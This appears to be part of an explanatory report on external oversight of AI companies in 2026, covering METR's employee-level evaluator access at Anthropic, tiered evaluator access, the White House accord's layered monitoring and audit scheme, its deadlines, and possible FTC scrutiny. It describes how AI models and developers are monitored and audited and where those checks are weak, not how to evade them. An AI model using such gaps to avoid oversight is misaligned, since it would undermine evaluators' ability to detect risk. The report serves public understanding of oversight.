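An auditor that depends on one developer's fees has a reason to avoid a harsh report, a problem long known in accounting. Having all developers pay into a shared fund, and having someone other than the developers choose the auditor, would weaken that motive.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access much like an employee's.

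Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

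Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and most evaluators get much less than METR:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Known evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Much like an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

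SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

These terms seem to have been hard to agree on. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks later told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. This dispute is hard to avoid because the details of how a company trains a model can be both its most valuable secret and important evidence of the risk.

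METR's access could fill several gaps in the documents. Its staff can read raw results, follow a model before its release and ask colleagues why they cancelled a test. This access greatly raises the chance of detection in the incentive calculation. The public will still have to trust METR's judgement about anything it can't publish, but METR has promised to describe the limits of its access, which will help readers decide how much to trust that judgement.

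UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. METR's access is comparable, but it has less power than a bank regulator. A bank can't choose or remove its inspectors, and the regulator can order it to change. Anthropic chose METR, which can publish a warning but can't stop a release.

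It is unclear who pays for METR's work. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, and its RSP rules out reviewers whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. It is also unclear whether METR has published anything based on the new access, or how far OpenAI has got with its own version.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a broader promise when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and has an independent committee of its board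 follow up on the reports.

This is a sensible structure that banks and other large companies already use. But the accord contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't settle who the auditors will be or what they must test, so even a brief examination could satisfy it. In the arrangement Mondaq describes, audit reports go to the board committee, with no stated duty to publish them, so outsiders might learn only that an audit took place.

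Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who would audit the auditors. Her cybersecurity firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would probably gain from rules that let only accredited auditors do the work. The question is still fair, because the companies choose and presumably pay their own auditors.

The accord had no public timetable for these steps until 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories and the White House announced several dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. Some auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist.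 Gallagher's worry about empty standards applies here too, because the companies will write them.

The government may do more later. It has set up a Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would be around the start of February 2027 if counted from the force's announcement on 4 October. Its tasks include considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

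The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might also give the accord some indirect force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an FTC investigation of several leading AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm expects the agency to compel documents and executives' testimony. A company could face a deception case if it advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned, but it would probably face only criticism if it admitted that it had missed the deadline.
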